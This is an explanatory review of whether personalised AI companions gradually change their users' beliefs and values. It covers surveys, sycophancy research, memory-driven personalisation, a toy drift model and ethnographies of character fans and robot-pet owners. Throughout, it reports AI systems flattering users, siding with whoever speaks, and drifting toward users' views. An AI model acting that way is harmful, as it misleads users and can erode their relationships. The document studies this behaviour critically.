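# Long-term value drift in users of personalised AI companions

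## What AI companions are and what value drift means

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known products built for this purpose, let a user keep talking with the same invented character. Other people get much the same thing from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, whose makers market them mainly for work and finding information. Both kinds of product run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People now keep such companions for months or years, and mostly hear agreement from them. "Value drift" is a gradual change in what users believe, want and care about as a result. Whether it happens is an open question.

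Defining AI companions by how people use them, rather than by product label, fits the evidence. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 467 adults in the United States and United Kingdom who talk to AI for social purposes. Three quarters named a general-purpose model as their companion, and only a fifth named a dedicated app. They had used their companion for an average of 19 months, though this varied very widely, and talked to AI companions for about five and a half hours a week.

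New York and California define AI companions differently. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) covers systems that remember earlier sessions and the user's preferences, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant that someone confides in every night might therefore meet California's definition but not New York's.

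### How a companion comes to fit its user

Every companion presents a persona, meaning a name, a character, a history and a way of speaking. Users can customise the persona by choosing parts of it. In ChatGPT, for instance, they can write standing "custom instructions" about what the system should know and how it should reply. Most people do little customisation. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that three quarters of those who use chatbots at least weekly leave the tone on its default setting.

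The system also adapts to the user, which is called personalisation, partly through memory of past conversations. A language model alone retains nothing between conversations, so the software around it stores text and adds some of it to what the model reads before replying. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a simple version for an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. After each day's chat, a second model summarised the user's circumstances, preferences and emotions, the advice the companion had given, and anything it had claimed about itself. Weekly summaries condensed the daily ones, and the companion's instructions included the accumulated result.

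A stored profile condenses information further, into a standing description of the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can currently draw on past chats when they seem relevant and continually updates a broad summary of what it has gathered about the user. Users can read, correct or delete this summary. They have to write custom instructions themselves, but the profile grows without any effort from them, and it can omit things that still shape a reply.

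### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary widely with the question asked. Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 33% had. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% used a product designed for companionship. Enock and Margetts asked about AI companions, giving character-based platforms such as Replika as examples. They found that 20% had ever used one, and nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for paid studies. Enock and Margetts warn that these people are probably more comfortable online than the average Briton, so both figures may be too high.

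American estimates also vary with wording. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults from a panel that represents all US adults, about half of whom never use chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Elon University's May 2026 poll, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". This broad category includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common by far was entertainment, which 66% of the group mentioned, while only 9% mentioned romantic chat.

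So occasional users far outnumber committed ones, but a slow change would be most likely to show in committed users. Their number may well be rising. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Newsday, the share of ChatGPT messages classed as "self-expression", which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9%.

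Among the 1,000 companion users in the Elon poll, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. Twenty-eight per cent had given it instructions about how to treat them, 19% had named it, and 16% had customised its personality. Thirty-five per cent, with a margin of error of just under four points, said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much. That figure includes only users who noticed the agreement and considered it excessive.

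### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views, feelings or actions whether or not the affirmation is warranted. There is nothing wrong with a companion agreeing with a true statement or acknowledging real grief. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives typical failures, such as telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story, or that resigning tomorrow without a plan sounds right. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish between sycophancy about facts (informational), judgements (cognitive) and feelings (affective). They also point out how little it resembles human flattery. An AI system isn't trying to get something from the user, as a human flatterer is, and the exchange is usually private,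 whereas other people often witness human flattery and can show their doubt.

How often AI models give sycophantic replies depends on the subject. Anthropic used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its Claude models what to do in their own lives. It found sycophantic replies in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, which are the sorts of subject people bring to a companion.

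Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems. They show people two answers to the same message, ask which is better, and adjust the model so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. The procedure does not distinguish answers chosen because they were right from answers chosen because they were pleasant, so any leaning towards agreement among the raters passes into the model. This danger became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model. Raters do lean towards agreement, but less than is usually suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of such choices. People favoured the more agreeable answer by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. The results depended a good deal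 on who was choosing. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to a public voting site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators recruited across five countries to represent diverse values very slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Personalisation can add to the tendency to agree that a model has from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undeserved agreement and put them to 14 models. Placing a profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different invented user also raised it, so a match with the user's own opinions cannot fully explain the effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement, but not in Meta's Llama 4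 Scout, possibly because that model is poor at writing profiles.

### Four things that can drift

Value drift is a lasting change in what a person believes, prefers or considers important that builds up over many interactions and that the person did not deliberately choose. The definition excludes changes in a direction the person chose, as when a man sets up a companion to help him stop drinking and a year later cares more about his health. It also excludes persuasion in a single conversation, such as talking someone out of a holiday.

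The word "value" is loose here, and covers four things that are worth keeping apart.

- **Beliefs** are what a person takes to be true. A woman who describes every quarrel with her sister to a sympathetic companion may come to believe that the sister has always resented her. Beliefs about AI can move as well: Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI assistants are conscious and whether insults cause them pain.
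- **Preferences** are what a person wants or would choose. Someone who used to ring a friend after a bad day may now prefer to open the app. Kirk and colleagues measured one such preference by asking how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 100 ("certainly").
- **Norms** are what a person regards as acceptable, in themselves and in others. A companion replies at once and puts up with being dropped mid-sentence. Its user might begin to find a friend's slow reply rude, or see nothing wrong with cancelling dinner at the last minute.
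- **Deeper values** are what a person holds important for its own sake, and they sit behind many particular choices. Someone who once thought that close friends owe each other the truth might, after some years of being soothed, come to care more about comfort than about candour.

Beliefs, preferences and deeper values can change separately. A person may choose a companion app most nights while still believing that human friendship matters more, much as smokers can still value their health. Beliefs and preferences are also far easier to measure, because researchers can ask about them directly. A change in deeper values would probably be slower and harder for the person to report. A measured change in what people say they want or choose is therefore best called a preference shift, which leaves open whether the change lasts and whether deeper values have changed too.

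### What evidence of drift requires

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI companions care less about human company than other people do. The companions may have changed them, or people who already cared less may have been the ones who took up companions. Something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, may also have caused both the isolation and the companion use. Researchers cannot tell from the survey alone which explanation is right, and conversation records do not settle the question either. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would otherwise have asked.

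The most reliable way to get the missing comparison group is to run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which treatment each participant receives. If the trial is large enough, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, age, temperament and even traits nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, which differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how much they encouraged a bond by voicing emotion, claiming experiences or showing personal investment. Since everyone talked to an AI, comparing the versions isolates the effect of that behaviour but does not measure the effect of using AI as such.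 To study that, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had one session each. However, they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

Evidence of drift also needs repeated measurement. Drift should build up with use, whereas a difference that appears in the first week and then stays flat is an initial reaction to the AI. Kirk and colleagues could distinguish the two patterns because participants rated the AI after every conversation and reported their attachment to it every week. They asked about AI consciousness only at the end. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison on that question, but nobody can tell how the groups diverged over time.

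Persistence after use stops is the easiest requirement for a study to miss. A preference for AI company that fades within weeks of stopping was closer to a habit than to a change in the person. Kirk and colleagues questioned people again after a month without contact with the study's AI, but only those who had used it for a single session. The participants who talked to it for four weeks gave their last answers on the final day.

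Then there is the matter of size. On a scale from 0 to 100, researchers often report the gap between two groups simply in points. To compare results across different scales they use an effect size, commonly written *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If two groups average 50 and 55 on some question, and the standard deviation is 25, then *d* is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If answers follow the usual bell curve, about 58% of the higher group would score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. A difference of this size is barely noticeable in one person. It could still matter across many millions of users, or if it kept growing over years of use, though an effect that appears in the first month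 may equally level off.

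## The case that agreeable companions gradually change their users

Whether a small early effect keeps growing depends on what produces it. Those who expect it to grow describe a feedback loop in which the companion learns what its user likes, the user gets used to what the companion supplies, and the companion then learns from a slightly changed user.

The idea is older than AI companions. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) applied it to recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. A recommender infers what people like from their clicks and shows them more of it. This affects what they click on next, so the system learns partly from clicks it has influenced. As Ashton and Franklin put it, "By learning preferences, the AI is changing preferences." This can happen without anyone intending it.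 If developers reward a system for predicting its users, it can raise its score by modelling them better or by making them more predictable. The score is the same either way, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the system serves people well or has changed them to suit what it offers.

Part of the case comes from psychology. People tend to grow fond of what they see often, and they can adopt a preference because somebody tells them it is theirs. In a 2012 experiment cited by Ashton and Franklin (2022), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly changed participants' recorded answers, and participants often shifted their views to match the false record. A companion also stores a record of what its user is like, and the contents keep reappearing in its replies. The evidence on recommenders is weaker. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*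 (2022), Ashton and Franklin support the point about predictability with computer simulations, whose artificial users change as the programmer has specified.

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, extend the worry to companion apps and add a commercial motive. Their title adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for attachment to something that promises a good life while getting in the way of one. They argue that companions give lonely people some relief, which keeps them from looking for relationships in which someone could care for them in return. They add that developers, who earn more the longer users stay, "can profit from prolonging the very loneliness problem they claim to solve". They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn only about three US cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising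 could raise this fivefold.

Critics expect agreeable companions to harm users in several ways. Constant affirmation can become a user's main way of managing their emotions, which makes the companion hard to give up. The developer can rewrite the character at any time, and only the user can get hurt. When Replika's maker, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide prevention information. Time with the companion can also replace time with people, so that users stop practising the skills that human relationships need. That loss matters most for value drift because it could persist after someone stops using the app.

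*Cruel companionship* is a work of theory, and Muldoon and Parke did not follow users over time. They write that "these dynamics don't affect every user of AI companions" and see the main danger as dependence among vulnerable people. They also leave out general-purpose assistants, because the companies behind them have different financial incentives. Most people who talk to AI for company use those assistants, so the commercial part of the argument applies only to a minority. The part about agreement applies more widely, because the way developers train general-purpose models also makes them sycophantic.

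In her *Science* commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry argues that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements and behaviour. The commentary accompanied *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reported experiments in which agreeable advice made people less willing to apologise. By friction, Perry means the discomfort of hearing that one is in the wrong. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American for *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She argues that the more of a person's feedback comes from a source that spares them this discomfort, the less they know how to get on with other people. Her argument doesn't depend on any company's business model. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments, shares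 the worry about social skills, according to Stanford (2026). If they are right, the people most at risk are those with the fewest other sources of correction.

### The loop, step by step

The woman in the earlier example, who tells a sympathetic companion about every quarrel with her sister, starts by choosing a persona that is warm, patient and on her side. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Reddit discussions in which men enjoyed "training" their Replika into an ideal girlfriend, though they also wanted a little spontaneity and sassiness. Most people don't do this much customisation, but the loop can start without any, because personalisation happens anyway.

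When a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the companion takes her side. It might well have taken her sister's side if her sister had been typing. *When the market asks no price* reports that language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. Agreement given to whoever is speaking is very weak evidence of who was right, but the user only sees the companion agree with her.

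*Characterizing the spiral*, which examines how chatbots might contribute to delusions, proposes that feeling understood can itself capture a person's beliefs, whatever the chatbot is validating. It cites Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tend to go on longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The endorsement may not be the cause, since people who are deep in a delusion may both attract more endorsement and write more. Delusions are also an extreme case, so the finding may not apply to everyday matters such as family quarrels.

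Because she feels understood, she tells the companion more, perhaps about her childhood or her marriage. Muldoon and Parke argue that companies design companions to invite and reward such disclosures. With each disclosure, the system's replies fit her more closely. The companion brings up her sister's wedding without prompting and uses the family nicknames. A good friend would also get to know her, but would have their own opinions and might have met the sister.

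Eventually she comes to hold other people to the companion's standard. When her husband asks whether she might have started the quarrel, the question feels disloyal. Muldoon and Parke worry especially about feminine personas that always accommodate the user, which "may change what users consider desirable or acceptable behaviour in human partners". Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call the general process "norm leakage", meaning that habits people form with AI carry over into how they treat each other. Because an AI system is articulate and capable but rarely insists on anything, heavy users may come to expect the same of people and find ordinary resistance strange or frustrating. So the woman talks to her husband a little less and to the companion a little more, and the cycle repeats.

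Gu and colleagues collect several experiments on carry-over, but few concern agreement. Tey and colleagues had people interact with GPT-4, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex (1,261 participants in total). Those who knew it was an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (*d* = 0.24, a small effect). Both groups talked to the same model, so the difference comes from believing that one's partner is a machine, and the result does not show how a more agreeable machine would affect people.

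In economic games with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger found that people cooperated less with other humans after playing with bots that refused to cooperate, but companions behave in nearly the opposite way. In a more relevant experiment, Kim and McGill found that when artificial agents displayed social and emotional abilities, people saw actual humans as less human and tolerated mistreatment of them more readily. Most of this evidence is short-term, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may practise patience or empathy with AI instead. A three-week trial from Stanford provides more direct evidence. Its participants reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions after using sycophantic AI.

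The loop as a whole is still a hypothesis. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise presents each link in its own account of companion harms, from causes to traits to harms, as a hypothesis to test. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the whole chain. If five links each held independently for half of users, all five would hold for only about 3% of them. The true figure would probably be higher, because users who confide a lot are probably also more likely to feel understood.

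### How the AI moves towards its user

The loop also requires the AI to change. A companion's underlying model normally stays the same from one conversation to the next, so any change in its replies has to come from the text the model is given beforehand.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, had them argue or read at length, and then asked the same questions again. In some tests, a second AI debated the model or tried to persuade it about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests. After ten rounds of debate, OpenAI's GPT-5 had switched its stated position 54.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had done so 24.9% of the time. GPT-5 switched 72.7% of the time when the other AI tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds,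 while the models' choices of action, tested separately, kept changing as the conversation went on.

Another of the tests looks more like companion use, because few people try to argue a companion out of its ethics and nobody in this test was trying to change the model's mind. The researchers gave models up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures to read, then asked them 51 survey questions on political issues. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, and five other models changed between 6.7% and 18.4% of theirs. The answers moved toward the politics of what the models had read.

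Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift in the two models they checked. The general slant of a text therefore seems to matter as well as its specific arguments. Months of one-sided stories about a user's sister might similarly bias a companion's advice about a colleague. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers did not study companion chat and measured only immediate shifts. They also used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng reports that more capable models were no more stable and often shifted further.

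Without memory, these shifts would end with the conversation. But *PersistBench* (2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of memories into every new conversation. A companion can therefore start each conversation already biased towards its user's views. Geng's claim that memory amplifies drift is plausible, but none of her team's four tasks used this kind of memory system.

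*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* provides better evidence on memory, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Stored profiles raised agreement more than other kinds of context did, with a 45% increase in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replies also reflected the user's viewpoint more, but only when the model could work out what that viewpoint was, which should be easy with someone who confides in it every night. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University likewise told Scientific American that in her research sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

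Two findings complicate this picture. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, even an unrelated user's history raised agreement, so some of the increase is a general response to personal material. There is no reason to expect that part to grow as the system learns more about a particular user. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents rely on stored memories when they should follow current evidence, and it found that existing memory systems often made this failure more common. The remembered views may be out of date. A companion that remembers the woman's anger at her sister from last spring could revive it after they have made up, which would hold her to an old opinion rather than lead her to a new one.

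### A toy model

A small calculation helps to show which parts of the argument matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers do not come from data. Let *x* be how much the woman blames her sister, on a ten-point scale, and let *h* be how much other people who know them both would blame the sister. The AI expresses the view *x* + *b*, which is her own opinion plus a little extra. In each conversation she moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's view. Since that view is always *b* ahead of her, she moves by *a* × *b*. Between conversations other people pull her back by a fraction *c* of her distance from them. Altogether, each conversation changes her view by

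change in *x* = *ab* + *c*(*h* − *x*)

She stops moving when the two pulls are equal, which happens at *x* = *h* + *ab*/*c*. If she starts out agreeing with everyone else, her shift after *n* conversations is

shift = (*ab*/*c*) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*)

Suppose *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05. The first conversation moves her by 0.05 points. Later ones move her less, because the pull from other people gets stronger as she moves away from them. Her total shift reaches 0.64 points after 20 conversations and eventually levels off at 1.0. She moves a full point even though the companion is never more than half a point ahead of her, because its view moves whenever hers does.

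| Setting | After 20 conversations | After 100 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Other people pull half as hard (*c* = 0.025) | 0.79 | 1.84 | 2.0 |
| Other people have no pull (*c* = 0) | 1.0 | 5.0 | No limit within the model |
| The AI only mirrors her (*b* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's view stays fixed at *h* + 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Halving the pull of other people doubles the final shift from one point to two. It makes much less difference early on, when the shifts are 0.64 and 0.79 points. A person who will drift by one point and a person who will drift by two would therefore be hard to tell apart in a month-long trial with a conversation every weekday.

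In the mirroring row, a companion that only repeats what the woman already thinks adds no drift. To move her, it has to go further than she does, for instance by calling her sister cruel when the woman has only called her thoughtless. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that people use the word "sycophancy" both for validating a belief and for elaborating on it, and in this model only elaboration causes drift. Mirroring could still do some harm if it replaced conversations with friends, because someone who was already angrier than the facts justified would then take longer to calm down.

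The last row shows how much the user's shift in opinion depends on the AI following her. An AI with a fixed opinion half a point from everyone else's moves her by only a third of a point, and could never take her past its own position. If the AI's view followed hers halfway, she would settle at 0.5. Experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest that real models follow their users to some extent, but don't show how far a companion would do so over months.

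### What the argument depends on

The model assumes that *b* always points the same way. If the companion exaggerated the sister's faults on Monday and the woman's own on Tuesday, the effects would largely cancel out. Sycophantic companions probably push users in the direction they already lean, so one woman might drift towards blaming her sister and another towards blaming herself. The average across users would then hardly move even though individuals did. A trial that compared only group averages could miss this, so researchers would also need to check whether people's views had spread further apart.

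It also assumes that she gives the companion the same weight in their hundredth conversation as in their first. She might trust it more as it got to know her, or she might notice that it always agrees and start to discount it. Glickman and Sharot's experiments give some support to a continuing influence. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, they showed that repeated feedback between people and AI can amplify biases in human judgement. But these were perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and influencing them is quite different from changing what a person holds important.

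The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the change lasts. If the woman deletes the app, *ab* disappears from the equation and other people go on pulling her back. At *c* = 0.05 she would lose half the shift in the time that 14 conversations used to take. Taken literally, then, the model predicts a preference shift that fades, but a shift has to last to count as value drift. It could last if the pull of other people had weakened permanently, either because her friendships have lapsed or because she has become less able to take criticism. Muldoon and Parke and Perry both expect something like this, and their case for lasting change depends on it. The shift could also last if her friends use similar companions and drift in the same direction, so that *h* moves as well.

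The view would be weaker if people with a sycophantic companion saw their friends as often as before and took their friends' advice as seriously, or if any change in attitude faded soon after they stopped using the companion. If users changed just as much with companions that disagreed when they should, then agreement would not be the cause. Gu and colleagues propose a comparison along these lines, in which researchers would track how users behave towards other people after using models tuned either for maximum deference or for humility without subservience.

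A month-long trial could test part of this. If answers on the ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2.5, a shift of 0.64 would be an effect of about *d* = 0.26. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from a trial of that size would be evidence against drift as fast as in the starting case. Distinguishing the starting case from the one where other people's pull is half as strong would take either more than 4,000 people per group after 20 conversations or a much longer trial.

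## What ethnographers found about long attachment to characters and robot pets

AI companions that can hold an open-ended conversation are too new for anyone to have followed their users for a decade. People have loved other artificial companions for much longer. Sony began selling its robot dog AIBO in 1999, and some fans of Japanese comics and games have been devoted to one character for ten years or more. Anthropologists and other researchers have spent time with AIBO owners and with these fans, mainly in Japan. Their work is the closest thing to a record of what years of affection for an artificial companion can look like.

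Much of this research is ethnography, in which a researcher spends months or years with a group of people, joining in their activities and talking to them. This reveals things a questionnaire would miss. For example, a man who calls a cartoon character his wife may be joking, making a vow, or both, and a researcher who has spent time with him can better tell which.

Ethnography provides much weaker evidence about how attachment changes people. Fieldwork usually starts when people are already attached, so any account of what they were like before depends on their memories. It also has no comparison group and misses people who lost interest before the researcher arrived. An ethnographer therefore can't tell how many people an attachment changes, or be sure that it changed anyone. But a few well-documented exceptions are enough to disprove sweeping claims, such as that nobody can love a robot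 without deluding themselves or that such love always isolates people.

### Fans and their characters

In *The Ethics of Affect*, Galbraith (2021) describes fieldwork in Akihabara, a Tokyo district full of shops selling comics, animation and games. From April 2014 to August 2015 he spent most of his time with men who play or make adult computer games. The player reads a story, makes choices and develops a relationship with a character drawn in the style of Japanese comics. A story takes at least several hours and has several possible endings. Most titles sell only 1,000 to 2,000 physical copies, so the men he met were dedicated fans of fairly obscure games.

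Fans call their feeling for such characters *moe*, a word that in everyday use can mean little more than finding something adorable. Galbraith uses it for an affective response to a fictional character, felt in the body as well as the mind, by someone who knows the character is fictional and responds to it as fiction. When he asked a companion in a shop whether the character on a game's cover was real, the man said that depended on what he meant by "real". She was real as a cartoon character, which was what the man wanted. Fans call characters "two-dimensional" and people "three-dimensional", and to this man it would have made no sense to call a woman on video two-dimensional.

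Galbraith's main argument is that fans have to keep working at the distinction between characters and real people. He calls this work "drawing lines" and considers it a form of ethics because it governs how fans treat both. They respond to a character as a character. They admit their desires, including the unsavoury ones, in front of others. They also recognise that they could harm real people, and take care not to. Men learn this from each other in shops, at events and in long conversations about games. In *The Ethics of Affect*, an interview about the book on the blog of its publisher, Stockholm University Press, Galbraith adds that the same surroundings can change what fans take for granted as real. Fans hold birthday parties for characters and take pillows printed with the characters' pictures to dances.

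Galbraith's argument allows for fiction to affect people. It draws on the religious studies scholar Joseph Laycock, who wrote about the 1980s American panic over Dungeons & Dragons. Laycock thought that role-playing affects how players see the world, and that practice in moving in and out of a game makes them better at telling the game from reality. He also described "corrupted play", in which the boundary blurs, sometimes with dangerous results. On this view, people stay clear about what is fictional because the fiction has a recognisable frame, which other people help to maintain.

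Galbraith found no sign that his companion's moral character had suffered. However, he calls his own account "partial", meaning both incomplete and written from a particular position. He chose to treat fans as teachers rather than suspects, which helps in understanding them but is not a good way to detect harm. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge, whom he argues against, holds that some images have a social meaning that players can't set aside just by pointing out that the image is fictional. Separating fiction from reality has a similar limit as a guard against value drift, because it only protects a person's beliefs about what is real. A man could know that a character is a drawing and still come to prefer her company to anyone else's.

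Another problem for women who play romance games is that thousands of others love the same man. Giard (2024), in *Love for a handsome man requires a lot of friends*, reports on research in Japan that began in 2016. She analysed the games, watched people play over four years and carried out fifty interviews with game designers and players. She describes the players she surveyed as about a dozen women. In these *otome* games, a player chooses a handsome character and reads a love story in short episodes, making decisions that lead to a declaration of love or to failure.

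A 29-year-old player called Chika told Giard that some fans refuse to share their favourite character and block any rival they find online. Most get along by assuming that each woman has her own version of him. Sachi, 35, compared her favourite to the moon, which is one body with millions of reflections. She considers herself his wife, and in 2017 she was one of 3,708 people who received an unofficial marriage certificate from a technology company. She also asked what the point of holding a wedding alone would be. Giard argues that only other fans can confirm that these relationships count, because neither law nor custom recognises them. At one event in a Tokyo chapel, about twenty women in wedding dress took turns posing beside a cardboard cut-out of the same groom and photographed each other.

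Game companies encourage these friendships. In a game called *Wolf Toxic*, players receive daily gifts from up to about fifty contacts, and thanking them earns the currency needed to progress in the love story. Companies also sell badges and figures in sealed packets, so that fans have to find each other to swap the ones they don't want. A marketing manager told Giard that a similar system of random capsule toys was "an unstoppable way for the producer to increase sales". Some of the resulting ties are shallow, but Giard writes that fans don't need deep or lasting friendships to feel less lonely, and that a nod between two strangers carrying the same character's badge can be enough.

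So loving a character doesn't have to isolate anyone. In the toy model of drift, other people pull the user back towards a common view, but Giard's players mostly get support for their attachment from each other. Some say openly that real men are less affectionate than fictional ones. She interprets their games as a way of resisting heavy pressure to marry and have children. Giard can't tell from her interviews whether these friendships make women care less about marriage or attract women who already cared less about it.

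### Akihiko Kondo and the end of a service

The best-known case is Akihiko Kondo, a school administrator who held an unofficial wedding in 2018 with Hatsune Miku, a computer-synthesised pop singer. Ben Dooley and Hisako Ueno profiled him for The New York Times in an article that the NZ Herald republished in 2022. Kondo first took comfort in Miku's songs in 2008, when bullying at work had left him depressed. In 2017 a company began selling Gatebox, a device about the size of a table lamp that shows a character as a small hologram its owner can interact with. Kondo proposed to the hologram, and it replied, "Please treat me well." His family and co-workers refused to come to the wedding, and the 39 guests were mostly strangers and online friends.

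During the pandemic, Gatebox's maker ended the service for Miku. Kondo said goodbye before work on the last day and came home to the words "network error". He told reporters that he would be faithful to her until he died. The German broadcaster DW reports that he still calls out "I'm home" to a Miku doll that cannot answer. His attachment outlasted the conversations, probably because it never depended on them. He had loved Miku for about nine years before the device appeared, and she continued to exist in songs, games and dolls after it stopped working. If a company shuts down an AI companion that one person created in private, the user may have nothing comparable left.

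Kondo says he knows that Miku isn't real, but that his feelings for her are. His case is weak evidence that a character can turn someone away from people, because by his own account he had already decided never to love a real person. Two other people in the profile are more relevant. Yasuaki Watanabe, a divorced man who married a character from an animated series, finds the relationship easier because it makes no demands on his time and he doesn't have to cater to anyone else. He also says it made him realise how self-centred he had been in his marriage. Kina Horikawa, who is 23, left a boyfriend who had become jealous of her fictional husband. Muldoon and Parke would see both stories as examples of what they fear. But Watanabe may also have learned something true about himself, and a newspaper profile doesn't give enough detail to judge whether Horikawa was wrong to leave her boyfriend.

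Public weddings are rare, but milder versions of these feelings are more common. DW cites a 2017 survey by the Japanese Association for Sex Education in which more than 10% of people aged 16 to 29 reported having had romantic feelings for a character in an animation or game. Among female university students, the figure was over 17%.

Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021), in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, analysed 71 online discussions about strong and lasting love or desire for fictional characters. They identified five recurring themes, which they label paradox, stigma, behaviours, asexuality and supernormal stimuli. Stigma is a good reason to study online discussions, since people may write things there that they would not tell a stranger in person. A "supernormal stimulus", a term from research on animal behaviour, is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a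 stronger response than the real thing. If characters work in this way, ordinary partners might come to seem dull beside them. That would be a preference shift, but the discussions can only show that the theme comes up, not how often such a shift happens.

All this assumes that love for a character is a version of love for a person. Yuu Matsuura, who writes about fictosexuality (sexual attraction to fictional characters), questions that assumption through an analogy with food. In *Mock Meat, That Imitates Meat but Is Not Meat* (Matsuura, 2024), he suggests that people probably first ate Taiwanese vegetarian meat because they wanted meat. He then asks whether, as the cuisine develops and gains enthusiasts, they will still want the same thing as people who love meat. If they don't, a researcher who treats devotion to a character as a shortage of human love is measuring the wrong thing. The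 analogy also suggests one way preferences could drift, since someone could take up a substitute because the real thing was unavailable and years later want the substitute for its own sake.

### Robot pets and their owners

Unlike game characters, robot pets occupy space in the home and react to their owners. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, White and Katsuno (2021) studied Buddhist memorial services for AIBO. Sony stopped making the robot in 2006 and later stopped repairing it, which distressed many owners. A former Sony employee then set up a repair company, A-FUN, that takes parts from robots beyond repair. Before staff dismantle these robots, which they call organ donors, a priest named Ōi Bungen holds a service to release their spirits. White attended the sixth service, in April 2018, where 109 AIBOs sat in rows on an altar in front of about fifty people.

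White and Katsuno interpret the mourners' mood as serious amusement, in which people treat the robot as alive while knowing that it is a machine, and enjoy the contradiction. Ōi's prayer refers to a spirit "seemingly within the machine", and the Japanese phrase leaves open whether there is one. Matsunaga, a media consultant and early adopter of companion robots, said he thinks his possessions have spirits "because I want to think so". White and Katsuno's interpretation also fits the fact that owners hand over their robot dogs for spare parts, which they presumably would not do if they really believed the dogs were alive.

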